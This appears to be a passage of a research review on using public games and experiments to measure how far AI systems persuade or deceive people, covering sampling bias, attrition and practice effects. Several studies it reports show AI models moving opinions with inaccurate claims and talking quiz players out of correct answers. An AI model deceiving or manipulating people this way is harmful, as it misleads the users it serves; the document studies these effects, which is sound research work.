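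Jones and colleagues had no control group that reconsidered the question alone, which would have measured how often students switch by chance. They assumed that a student with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, would do so with probability (1 − *c*)/2, so that a student who was certain would never switch and one with no idea would switch half the time. The average chance of switching under this assumption was 40%, so the model's influence was closer to 39 points than to 79.

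### Why a quiz is the easiest persuasion game to build

It is much easier to keep both groups until the end in a quiz game than in a sugar-tax game, because the control group still plays the quiz, only without a helper. In a sugar-tax game, the control group has to chat about something else, and players who came for an argument may well leave.

Using questions with known answers solves other problems too. Players can earn points for being right, which gives them a reason to choose the answer they believe. They don't have to give an opinion before the chat, so they have no first answer to stick to. Because the game assigns the AI's side at random, researchers can measure separately how much it helps people and how much it deceives them. Researchers can also correct any false beliefs by showing players the right answer at the end, as Liu and colleagues did.

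Unlike participants in a supervised study, players of a public quiz can look up the answers or share them, so the game needs a large and changing supply of questions. Forecasting questions, such as ones about next month's weather, help because the answers aren't known yet, but players have to wait for their scores.

Few people care who painted *The Scream*, so they lose nothing by giving up a guess about it. Changing their mind about immigration, though, may mean disagreeing with their friends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having so little at stake in the quiz could have made people easier to persuade. A quiz game can show that an AI can talk people out of a correct answer, but not how far it would change their political views.

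### How AI compares with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test on political opinions. It covers four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people from Prolific had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with an AI about something non-political. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

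The researchers went to great lengths to find good human persuaders. Some had won places through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, received about eight hours' pay for preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. The table gives effects in points on the 0–100 scale:

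| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on average. (Their lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment and the other leads from all three combined, so the columns don't add up to quite the same total.)

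Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The models wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's pace and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. A game that records only opinions therefore couldn't distinguish honest persuasion from deception, so its makers would also have to check the AI's claims.

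The fourth experiment measured action by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average gift was 21p higher among people who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7p higher among those who talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same proposals, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. An AI can therefore greatly change what people say right after a chat without having much effect on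 what they go on thinking. A game that stops at the end of the chat would measure only the immediate change.

### What happened when anyone could take part

These participants were paid, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it is hard to hold people's attention this long outside a paid survey. In everyday use, persuasive conversations with a chatbot seldom start, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. A public game would add people who give their attention without payment, including many who would never join a survey panel. It could also cover far more topics than the ten in these experiments and test each new model within days.

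The closest thing to such a game so far is DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues first tested it on more than 2,000 recruited believers. Costello says in an American University interview, *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, that belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The team also put the chatbot on a public website, mainly so people could try it themselves, and about 65,000 did after *The New York Times* featured it.

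Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the website's first few months, when it had just over 30,000 visitors. Visitors described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their certainty from 0 to 100, exchanged a few messages with the AI and rated their certainty again. Afterwards 61% were less certain, 23% hadn't changed and 17% were more certain.

These figures don't show that the chatbot changed anyone's mind, because the website had no control group. Many visitors began in the upper half of the scale, where there is more room to fall than to rise, so some would have given a lower number the second time even without an argument. The 61% also can't confirm the 20% from the recruited study, since the 61% is a share of people and the 20% is an average change.

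The great majority of the website's visitors also left before finishing, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, no more than 5% of people left after being matched with a partner. The website's visitors were also unusual in that more had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma, and 68% leaned Democratic while 11.5% leaned Republican.

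Some visitors didn't hold the belief that the chatbot was supposed to correct. Of those who wrote at least 30 characters, a language model classified 44% as not having described a conspiracy theory, and two-thirds of that group carried on anyway. In the ratings, 6% of people marked 0 both before and after. Another 3% marked 50, the slider's starting point, both times, so they may never have moved it.

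A website could easily avoid several of these faults. It could start the slider with no value marked, end the session for people who don't hold the belief, and randomly give some visitors a conversation about something else. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) shows that a study can combine open recruitment with random assignment. It recruited 200 people through public online groups and randomly assigned them to a human or a chatbot, either in a discussion or through written paragraphs. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that chatbots can match people at persuasion. But with 50 people in each condition, and opinions as varied as in the sugar-tax example, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be about 5 points without adjusting for opening opinions, which is larger than the AI's lead over the elite debaters.

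Keeping a control group is harder for a website than for a paid panel, because unpaid visitors have little reason to chat about an unrelated topic such as gardening. One solution is to have half of the players debate a sugar tax and the other half a ban on private jets, then ask everyone for their final opinions on both. Each group would be the control for the other, provided that arguing about one subject doesn't affect opinions on the other.

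### When an opinion is a move in the game

People who enjoy debating may treat the opinion scale as part of the contest. DebunkBot's opening page invited visitors to test their beliefs against an AI and asked whether they would change their minds. Dollman suggests that this made holding firm feel like winning. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of people, was 100 before and 100 after. He suspects that some of these people were joking or didn't understand the scale.

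Players who treat the slider as part of the game could bias the result in either direction. One who wants to win might refuse to move it even after being privately persuaded. Another might move it 40 points to reward a clever argument without changing their mind. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because only players who have just argued about the subject have an opponent to beat or reward.

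One remedy is to give players something to lose by answering insincerely. In a quiz or a forecast, that can be points or money. Opinions about a sugar tax can't be marked right or wrong, but the game could give each player £1 to divide between a group that campaigns for the tax and one that campaigns against it. Players would then have to give real money to a cause they oppose to keep up a pretence.

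A donation is only indirect evidence that a player meant what they marked on the scale, though. Players may treat a pound they got from the game as another token to play with. The petition experiments also found that opinions and actions can respond to different arguments, so a player who gives nothing may still have changed their mind.

It also helps to ask players about their beliefs again after the contest, when they have nothing to win. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello and colleagues, describes a quick version of this, in which participants rated their belief a third time after learning what the experiment had been about. That leaves little time for the argument's immediate effect to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues waited months, and they argue that an effect that lasts that long is hard to explain as inattention or a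 wish to please the researchers.

That argument works for the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 could have been real changes of mind that faded or insincere answers given out of politeness, and we can't tell which from a single follow-up. Asking at several intervals would help, because insincere answers should disappear as soon as the game ends, while real changes of mind should fade more gradually. If the effect had already fallen to 2 points by the next morning, insincere answers would be the more likely explanation.

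A public game is at its greatest disadvantage when following up with participants. Hackenburg and colleagues could reach theirs through Prolific and pay them to return, and about 69% of those in the opinion experiments returned. Visitors to a website are anonymous unless they leave an address, and those who leave one are probably the ones who most enjoyed the argument. A game could offer every player a reason to return that is unrelated to the debate, such as seeing the results of their forecasts, and then ask about the sugar tax among several other questions.

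## Who chooses to play, and when does that distort the result?

People decide whether to play a public game, and a small share of players usually do most of the playing. Both can badly distort an estimate of how many people an AI system fools. They do less harm to a comparison between two AI systems, though they can distort that too.

### A few players supply most of the data

*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) covers seven projects that began in 2010 on Zooniverse, a citizen science website. In total, 100,386 people took part during the projects' first 180 days. The most active 10% made 79% of the contributions on average, ranging from 71% to 88% across projects. About 73% of people never returned after their first day, and they supplied only 15% of the work.

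Players contribute unevenly to public AI games too. In the 2026 audio game, the 8% of players who were still judging clips at round 50 supplied at least 19% of the judgements.

Frequent players can distort the result if they are easier or harder to fool than other players. Suppose the most active 10% of players make 79% of the guesses, and a bot fools them 25% of the time but everyone else 40% of the time. The bot then succeeds in 28% of games, although the average player has a 38.5% chance of being fooled. Researchers can correct this by calculating a rate for each player and averaging those rates, or by using only each player's first game.

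Neither correction helps if the players as a group differ from everyone else. Sauermann and Franzoni had no background information about the Zooniverse volunteers, so they couldn't check for such differences. The Moral Machine, where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare, provides better evidence about who takes part.

### Who played the Moral Machine

By the end of 2017, 2.3 million people had used the Moral Machine. About 586,000 of them answered an optional demographic survey. Only 27% of those were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. The users who skipped the survey may have differed from those who answered it.

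*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) suggests that its players could represent technically minded people interested in AI and driverless cars, who are likely to be the first to use such cars, but acknowledges that this is hard to verify. The argument is reasonable for driverless cars but wouldn't work for most studies of deception. For example, a bank that wants to know how many customers a cloned voice would fool has to include customers who would never visit a website about AI.

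Unequal contributions had little effect on the results of *The Moral Machine experiment*. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each person's first completed session, and the results were similar in direction and size. They also acknowledge that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

Players could only choose which group would die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format created the apparent preference for valuing some lives over others. If they are right, even a representative sample of the public would have given misleading answers.

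Other games exclude people in less obvious ways. Coutrot and Spiers note that a task that requires a smartphone can exclude older people. Salouhou and colleagues describe a study of the game Tunnel Runner, in which people who seldom play video games did as well as frequent players on simple reaction tasks but gave less precise data on complex ones. If an AI game is complicated, researchers could therefore mistake trouble with the controls for susceptibility to deception.

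### How a tiny correlation can spoil a huge sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average among people who take part and the average in the whole population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that plays, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and the outcome. If people the AI would fool are less likely to play, *ρ* is negative and the game makes the public look harder to fool than it is.

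The formula follows from algebra, so it holds however people came to play. The error equals the covariance between playing and the outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is *ρ* multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for playing and *σ* for the outcome. Dividing by *f* gives the formula above.

A hypothetical game draws 1.5 million players from a population of a billion and measures how often a particular bot fools them. The bot would fool exactly half of the population. Then *f* is 0.0015, the square root is about 25.8 and *σ* is 0.5. If *ρ* is −0.005, the error is −0.005 × 25.8 × 0.5, or about −6.5 percentage points, so the estimate from the game would be 43.5% instead of 50%.

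A random sample of about 60 people would be just as accurate, because its standard error is 0.5/√60, which is also about 6.5 points. Yet the usual formula for a random sample would give the game a margin of error of only 0.08 points, so the researchers would be very confident in a badly wrong figure.

A correlation of −0.005 can still matter, since it looks small mainly because hardly anyone plays. In this example, about 1.3 in every thousand people the bot would fool take part, compared with 1.7 in every thousand people it would not fool. That difference could easily arise if people who know more about chatbots are keener to play.

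Meng estimated a correlation of about the same size for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to take part and report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400. No one has measured the correlation for a public AI game, where it could be smaller or much larger. Researchers can't estimate it from the game's data alone, because everyone in the data chose to play.

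More players may not help either. If the hypothetical game grew to 3 million players but the mix of players stayed the same, the error would still be 6.5 points, and the correlation would strengthen from −0.005 to about −0.007. If the correlation instead stayed at −0.005, the error would fall to about 4.6 points.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that recruited Americans through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A polling company's online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points.

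The bias can also differ greatly between countries. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey typically had 25,000 respondents a week and overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points. Its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of two people. Even after weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A ranking of countries by their results in a game might therefore reflect how unusual each country's players are.

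### Levels and differences

These errors affect estimates of levels, such as the share of people who are vaccinated or whom a bot fools. Estimates of the difference between two levels can be more accurate, because a bias that affects both equally cancels out. If a game underestimates the success rates of two bots by 6 percentage points each, the measured gap between them is still correct.

Yang and colleagues found some support for this in the American Facebook survey. Between February and May 2021, its estimate of the vaccination rate was typically wrong by 13 points, but its estimate of the weekly change was wrong by only 0.7 points. It also correctly showed that women were more likely to be vaccinated than men, although it understated the gap by about 3 points.

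Bradley and colleagues are less optimistic about trends, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in mid-May. The two findings are compatible. The survey could measure one week's change fairly well and still be badly wrong about a whole season, since an error of 0.7 points a week, always in the same direction, adds up to almost 10 points over 14 weeks.

It also ranked the states poorly in March, when its rank correlation with official figures was only 0.31 (1 would mean an identical order), though this rose to 0.78 by May. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. That seems right, and it also means researchers can't assume that every difference a survey shows is reliable.

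The bias is especially unlikely to cancel out when two groups of players join at different times, as they did in the two rounds of the audio game. Comparing two voice systems within the same round is safer, particularly if the game randomly assigns each player to one of them.

### When the better deceiver depends on who is playing

Random assignment gives a fair comparison of two AI systems among the people who play, but it doesn't guarantee that the same system would be more deceptive to people who don't.

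Suppose system A fools 30% of experts and 60% of novices, while system B fools 40% of experts and 55% of novices. Experts make up 80% of players but only 20% of the population:

| Group | Fooled by A | Fooled by B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 40% |
| Novices | 60% | 55% |
| Players (80% experts) | 36% | 43% |
| Population (20% experts) | 54% | 52% |

The game would correctly show that B fools more players than A, by 7 percentage points. But a regulator who concluded that B was the greater danger to the public would be wrong, because A fools slightly more of the population. The ranking changes when experts make up a third of the group. Adding more players would make the regulator more confident without correcting the error.

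A reversal is possible here only because A does better with novices and B does better with experts. If A fooled more people in both groups, it would fool more people overall, whatever the mix. Researchers should therefore report results separately by players' experience level. If the ranking is the same in every group, the proportion of experts can't reverse it, although some other, unrecorded trait still might.

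The choice of players may have affected how models ranked in Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiments. When neither model was given a persona, GPT-4.5 passed as the human slightly more often than Llama 3.1 among undergraduates but slightly less often among Prolific participants. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but they show how easily two groups could rank the same models differently.

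### Do experimental results carry over to other people?

There is good evidence that many experimental results carry over. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 pairs of survey experiments with 101,745 responses in total. Each pair consisted of the same experiment run on a nationally representative American sample and on a convenience sample of online workers.

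The effects usually agreed closely. The main reason seemed to be that most treatments had similar effects on different kinds of people, such as men and women or Democrats and Republicans. If an argument moves everyone by about 5 points, the average effect will be about 5 points whoever takes part.

This is encouraging for change-my-mind games, which resemble these experiments. If a chatbot's argument for a sugar tax works equally well on most people, an unrepresentative group of players can give a good estimate of its average effect. But the evidence doesn't support using the players' average opinion of the tax as an estimate of the public's.

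This evidence is less reassuring for games about detecting AI. Whether a cloned voice fools someone probably depends on their experience with such voices, which may also draw them to the game. The online workers had joined a platform to earn money, whereas players of a deepfake game have often sought it out because the subject interests them. Researchers would need similar pairs of studies, using the same AI outputs, before assuming that effects on susceptibility carry over as well.

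### Reweighting the players

Poststratification is a way to correct an unrepresentative sample after collecting the data. Researchers divide players into groups, or cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree. They calculate the result in each cell and then average the cells according to their share of the population:

estimate = sum of (cell's share of the population × average result in the cell)

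In the example with experts and novices, this would mean weighting experts at 20% instead of 80%. The estimates would become 54% for A and 52% for B, which are correct.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) showed how well this can work in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. Before the 2012 US presidential election, they polled users of the Xbox games console, and 345,858 people answered at least once. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers wrongly pointed to an easy victory for Mitt Romney.

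The researchers divided respondents into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008. Most cells contained few people or none, so they used a statistical model to estimate each one partly from similar cells. They then weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls. The result was close to the forecasts of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

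The researchers could correct the Xbox poll for the traits that mattered most, an advantage that AI games usually lack. Party and past vote predict very well how someone will vote, and the exit polls showed how common each combination was among voters.

Awad and colleagues had less information about the Moral Machine's American players when they reweighted the results. They used age, sex, income and education to define 300 cells, 280 of which contained players. The 20 empty cells held less than 4% of the census sample. After reweighting, eight of the nine preferences kept their direction and order. The exception, whether to spare pedestrians or passengers, was one of the weakest preferences.

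This shows that the imbalance in those four traits didn't produce the main results, but not that the players were like other Americans. As Awad and colleagues acknowledge, the method makes the strong assumption that the women who chose to play resemble women of the same age, income and education who didn't.

The vaccine surveys show how wrong that assumption can be. The Facebook survey's weights left out education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. But a second large survey, from the US Census Bureau, weighted for education and race, and Bradley and colleagues found that it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Its respondents must have answered inaccurately or differed from other people in a way the weights didn't capture.

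For AI games, the missing trait may well be interest in AI. Suppose that in every cell, AI enthusiasts are 10% of the population but 70% of players, and that a bot fools 30% of enthusiasts and 60% of other people. The bot would fool 57% of the population but 39% of players. Reweighting by age, sex and education would leave the 39% unchanged, because enthusiasts would be equally overrepresented in every cell.

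Besides asking players how interested they are in AI, researchers need to know how common each level of interest is in the population, ideally from a properly sampled survey that asks the same question in the same words. If enthusiasts make up 10% of the population, researchers could then give them a weight of 10% and recover the correct figure. This assumes that enthusiasts who play are as easy to fool as enthusiasts who don't.

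A closely related trait can help when the ideal one isn't available. Yang and colleagues used official vaccination figures to correct the Facebook survey's estimate of how many Americans were unwilling to be vaccinated, which cut the typical error from about 13 points to 1. That probably overstates how well the method works, because the benchmark was another survey that they had adjusted in a similar way. For an AI game, a comparable trait might be how often people use chatbots, if that predicts which people the AI fools.

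### Website visitors and recruited participants

A more direct check is to give the same task to people who didn't find the game themselves. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) did this in the second experiment of *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*. Participants watched videos one at a time and judged whether each was a deepfake, a video in which AI has altered a person's face or actions. They included 9,188 visitors who had come to the website on their own and 304 people recruited through Prolific.

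The visitors were somewhat more accurate than the recruited participants, perhaps because people who are good at spotting deepfakes are keener to try. Visitors who found the task hard may also have left sooner, since they could leave whenever they liked, while the recruited participants were being paid.

The comparison also can't show how much the visitors differed from the public, because Prolific members also volunteer for online studies and are probably more comfortable with computers than average. If both groups were better than the public at spotting deepfakes, the gap between them would understate the bias.

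Still, the second group doesn't have to be large to be useful. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the average for 304 people has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to reveal a bias of 3 or 4 points in a website's results, however many visitors the site has. How the researchers choose those 304 people matters much more than adding another thousand people.

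### When more players leave one version than another

Differential attrition, in which different kinds of people leave each version of a game, can make even a randomised comparison show an effect that doesn't exist.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016) used a deliberately absurd experiment in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* to show how dropout can distort a result. They asked some online participants to imagine applying eyeliner and others to imagine applying aftershave, and then asked everyone's weight. The eyeliner group reported weighing less because more men had dropped out of it, and men weigh more on average.

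Nobody would believe that result, but a similar one in a persuasion study could look convincing. In another of Zhou and Fishbach's experiments, explaining their views on gun rights seemed to make people less supportive of gun rights, but this too was an effect of who had dropped out. They saw 30% to 50% of participants drop out of some fairly ordinary online experiments, even though it meant giving up their payment. Players of a free game have no payment to lose, and nine in ten sessions of So Long Sucker were never finished.

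Suppose a game randomly assigns 1,000 players to each of two chatbots, and each bot fools 400 of them. Everyone assigned to the first bot gives a verdict. The second bot is irritating, and half of the 600 players who recognise it as a bot leave before giving theirs. The game then has 700 verdicts on the second bot, 400 of them wrong, so the bot appears to fool 57% of players instead of 40%, because everyone who left had recognised it.

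Reweighting by age or sex wouldn't fix this, because the players left after recognising the bot, which is what the game is meant to measure. Equal numbers of departures wouldn't prove the comparison fair either, because one bot might drive away players who saw through it while the other bored players who hadn't.

Researchers can at least record every assignment, report how many players left each version, and calculate the range of possible results. The second bot's true rate would be 40% if it had fooled none of the 300 players who left, and 70% if it had fooled all of them. The first bot's 40% is at the bottom of that range, so researchers can't conclude from the data that the second bot is more deceptive. With 30 missing players instead of 300, the range would be only 3 points wide.

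## How do players change as they play?

Players of the 2026 audio game seemed to improve as they played. Müller and Choong report 67.0% accuracy in the first five rounds and 71.0% among players past round 15, with no further rise after about round 20. But only 136 of the 1,768 players were left by round 50, so the later figures come from a small and possibly unusual part of the original group. Practice could explain the rise, but so could weaker players dropping out.

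### How a practice curve can rise when nobody learns

Suppose 1,000 people play a spot-the-fake game. Half of them are right 60% of the time, the other half are right 75% of the time, and none of them ever improves. Everyone plays five rounds. From then on, 10% of the remaining weaker players and 4% of the remaining stronger ones leave after each round:

| Round | Weaker players left | Stronger players left | Average accuracy |
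|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 67.5% |
| 10 | 295 | 408 | 68.7% |
| 20 | 103 | 271 | 70.9% |
| 30 | 36 | 180 | 72.5% |
| 50 | 4 | 80 | 74.2% |

By round 20 the average has risen by 3.4 percentage points, nearly as much as in the audio game, and by round 50 a similar share of players has quit. So quitting alone could produce a rise as large as the one Müller and Choong report. The shape of the rise matches less well, because their average levelled off after round 20 while the example's keeps rising. But the example's average would level off too if the weaker players mostly quit early, so the plateau doesn't rule out this explanation.

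Players who quit early are sometimes weaker than those who stay and sometimes stronger. *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions* (Steyvers and Benjamin, 2019) drew on 54 million plays of three games on the brain-training website Lumosity, with each timed play scored by the number of correct answers. Among people aged 61 to 70 who played a memory game, those who quit after 15 to 25 plays averaged 33.6 on their first three, compared with 37.2 for those who played at least 60 times. But among people in their twenties who played a task-switching game, the early quitters started higher than those who stayed, at 60.3 against 57.8. When good players get bored and leave, the average score rises more slowly than individual players improve.

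### Comparing players with their own earlier rounds

The usual remedy is to compare each player's later rounds with their own earlier ones. In the example above, this would correctly show no improvement, because each player is as accurate at round 50 as at round 5.

Data from players who stay can't show how those who quit would have done. In Lumosity's task-switching game, users aged 61 to 70 who quit after 30 to 50 plays started with almost the same scores as those who played at least 100 times (37.5 and 38.2). By plays 28 to 30, they were three points behind. Slower learners were more likely to leave, so the average improvement among those who stayed overstates what practice would do for everyone. To correct for this, Steyvers and Benjamin fitted a learning curve to each person and extended it past the point where the person quit. This markedly changed the comparison between age groups,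 but it assumes that the quitters would have stayed on the same curve.

Stafford and Vaci (2022), in *Maximizing the potential of digital games for understanding skill acquisition*, recommend fitting individual curves in game research generally. A simple version is:

performance at round *t* = *u* − *a* × *t*^(−*c*)

Here *u* is the player's ceiling, *a* is how far below the ceiling the player starts, and *c* (unrelated to response bias) is how quickly the gap closes. The curve separates someone who starts well from someone who learns fast. Fitting it takes a lot of data, though, and a detection game yields only one right or wrong answer per round. For a player who is right 70% of the time, the difference between five early rounds and five later ones has a standard error of 29 percentage points. Averaging over about 840 players who reached the later rounds would bring the standard error down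 to 1 point.

Comparing players with their own earlier rounds can hide real learning if players tend to quit after an unlucky start. Suppose every player is right 67% of the time and never improves, and anyone who gets fewer than three of the first five clips right quits. The players who stay will have averaged 75% in those five rounds, because those with poor starts have left, and they will average 67% afterwards. The comparison would show an 8-point decline although nobody got worse.

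### What practice did in a game with 850,000 players

*Tracing the trajectory of skill learning with a very large sample* (Stafford and Dewar, 2014) analysed two months of scores from Axon, an online game in which players grow a nerve cell by clicking quickly on nearby targets. The data covered 854,064 players, counted by browser because the game didn't record who was playing. The most common number of plays was one, and only 45,672 players, about 5%, played more than nine times.

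Average scores rose with each play for up to about 100 plays. Stafford and Dewar divided the persistent players into five groups by their highest score. The best group was ahead from the first plays and improved faster, so practice widened the gap. If AI games work the same way, a leaderboard full of experienced players is a poor guide to how much practice would help an average one.

Players who took breaks also tended to score higher. Among people who played more than 14 times, those who spread their first ten plays over more than a day went on to score about 7% higher than those who played all ten within a day, roughly the same gain as from five extra plays. Stafford and Dewar didn't assign anyone to take a break, and people who come back the next day may be keener. But when they compared players with similar first scores, the two groups' scores began to differ at about the time one group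 took its break, which makes it more likely that the break itself helped.

Some of what players gain may not last. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* followed 39,157 Lumosity users over five years, with interruptions of many lengths. The model that best described their performance combined long-term skill with "task-set preparedness", which roughly means being warmed up for a particular task. A player who is warmed up by round 20 of an audio game will no longer be warmed up when they answer the phone a week later.

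### Skill, suspicion and familiarity

A player whose score rises may have learned to tell fake from real, become more suspicious of everything, or got used to the tricks of one game. Getting used to one game's tricks may not help at all outside that game.

Greater suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the rise in the audio game, because about half the clips are real and a more suspicious player loses on those what they gain on fakes. If players had no response bias, the rise from 67% to 71% would mean that sensitivity (d′) went from 0.88 to 1.11. For a change in bias alone to produce the same rise, beginners would have to start out extremely biased, for example calling 89% of fakes and 55% of real clips fake, but players as a whole leaned only slightly towards "fake". Müller and Choong's practice curve combines real and fake clips, but their released data include the number of each round,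 so anyone could plot the two separately.

On turingtest.live, the public Turing test from 2023, accuracy also rose with the number of games played. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports that it rose both when the partner was an AI and when it was a person. Greater suspicion couldn't have caused both increases, because it would have made interrogators less accurate with people. The AI witness November passed as human in 43% of interrogators' first games but only about 28% of later ones, judging from the totals. Interrogators also judged real people to be human slightly more often, in 68% of later games compared with 63% of first ones. These figures put d′ at about 0.5 in first games and 1 in later ones, though the true change could be considerably smaller because November played so few first games. The later games also came from persistent players, and 88% of participants played fewer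 than four games.

Part of this improvement probably came from familiarity with the game. The reasons that interrogators gave for their verdicts included "recognizes persona" and "no humans online". Someone who has met the same persona before, or who knows when the site is quiet, can get the right answer without being any better at spotting bots elsewhere. Familiarity may also have misled players. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, passed as human in 15% of first games but about 24% of later ones, perhaps because players had learned how GPT-4 writes and ELIZA writes nothing like it. With only 39 first games, the difference could also be chance.

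In the audio game, a player who judges 20 clips hears about ten fakes from a pool of 138 voice systems, so few players could have become familiar with any one system. They are more likely to become familiar with the real clips, which come from only three collections. One of these, LJSpeech, consists of one woman reading aloud, and a regular player could learn to recognise her voice. Researchers can test for this by checking whether experienced players keep their advantage on voices and systems they haven't heard before.

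### Did Bad News make people better judges?

Researchers have argued for several years about whether Bad News, a game about fake news rather than AI, teaches players to recognize misinformation or just makes them more suspicious. Players learn six common misinformation techniques by playing someone who spreads fake news. The game is meant to work like a vaccine, with a small dose of manipulation protecting people against larger ones. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden reported that the game increased people's resistance to fake news and their confidence.

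*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Those studies had compared people's average ratings of news items before and after playing, and most had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham plotted hits against false alarms at each point on the rating scale, which separates discrimination from bias with fewer assumptions than d′ needs. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players rate both as more false but didn't improve discrimination.

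Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that someone who rejects sound evidence for a vaccine may end up worse off than someone who believes phone masts cause COVID-19.

Higham argues elsewhere that simple comparisons can miss the problem even when they include true items. A player with a d′ of 1 who leans strongly towards "real" might call 31% of fakes and 7% of true items fake, a gap of 24 points. If the player drops that lean and nothing else changes, the figures become 69% and 31%. The gap grows to 38 points, which looks like better judgement even though d′ is still 1.

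*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, also using signal detection theory, and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, is a co-author. This much larger body of evidence should probably count for more on whether this kind of training can work, but it is weaker evidence about Bad News itself because it pools several interventions. The choice of true items may explain part of the disagreement, because even a reader who has become wary can easily accept a dull and obviously true headline.

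Both sides judge these games by whether players' discrimination improves, and anyone who claims that an AI game trains its players should do the same.

### Incentives, and training against persuasion

Whether players improve can depend on their incentives. In Real or Fake Text, an online game, players read a passage one sentence at a time and say when a machine has taken over from the human writer. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that players often struggled and varied widely in skill, but could improve over time with the right incentives. If players in an unpaid game don't improve with practice, the reason may therefore be only that they weren't trying to learn.

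Improvement is harder to define in a persuasion game. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge et al., 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, then choose the replies that earn the highest reward, while a score tracks their progress. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants, recruited through Prolific, then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to a charity, pressed them for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

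The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If the chatbot would otherwise persuade 50% of people, it would persuade about 37% after the tutorial. The margin of error on that 37% runs from 26% to 49%, so the true effect could be tiny. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose any real money.

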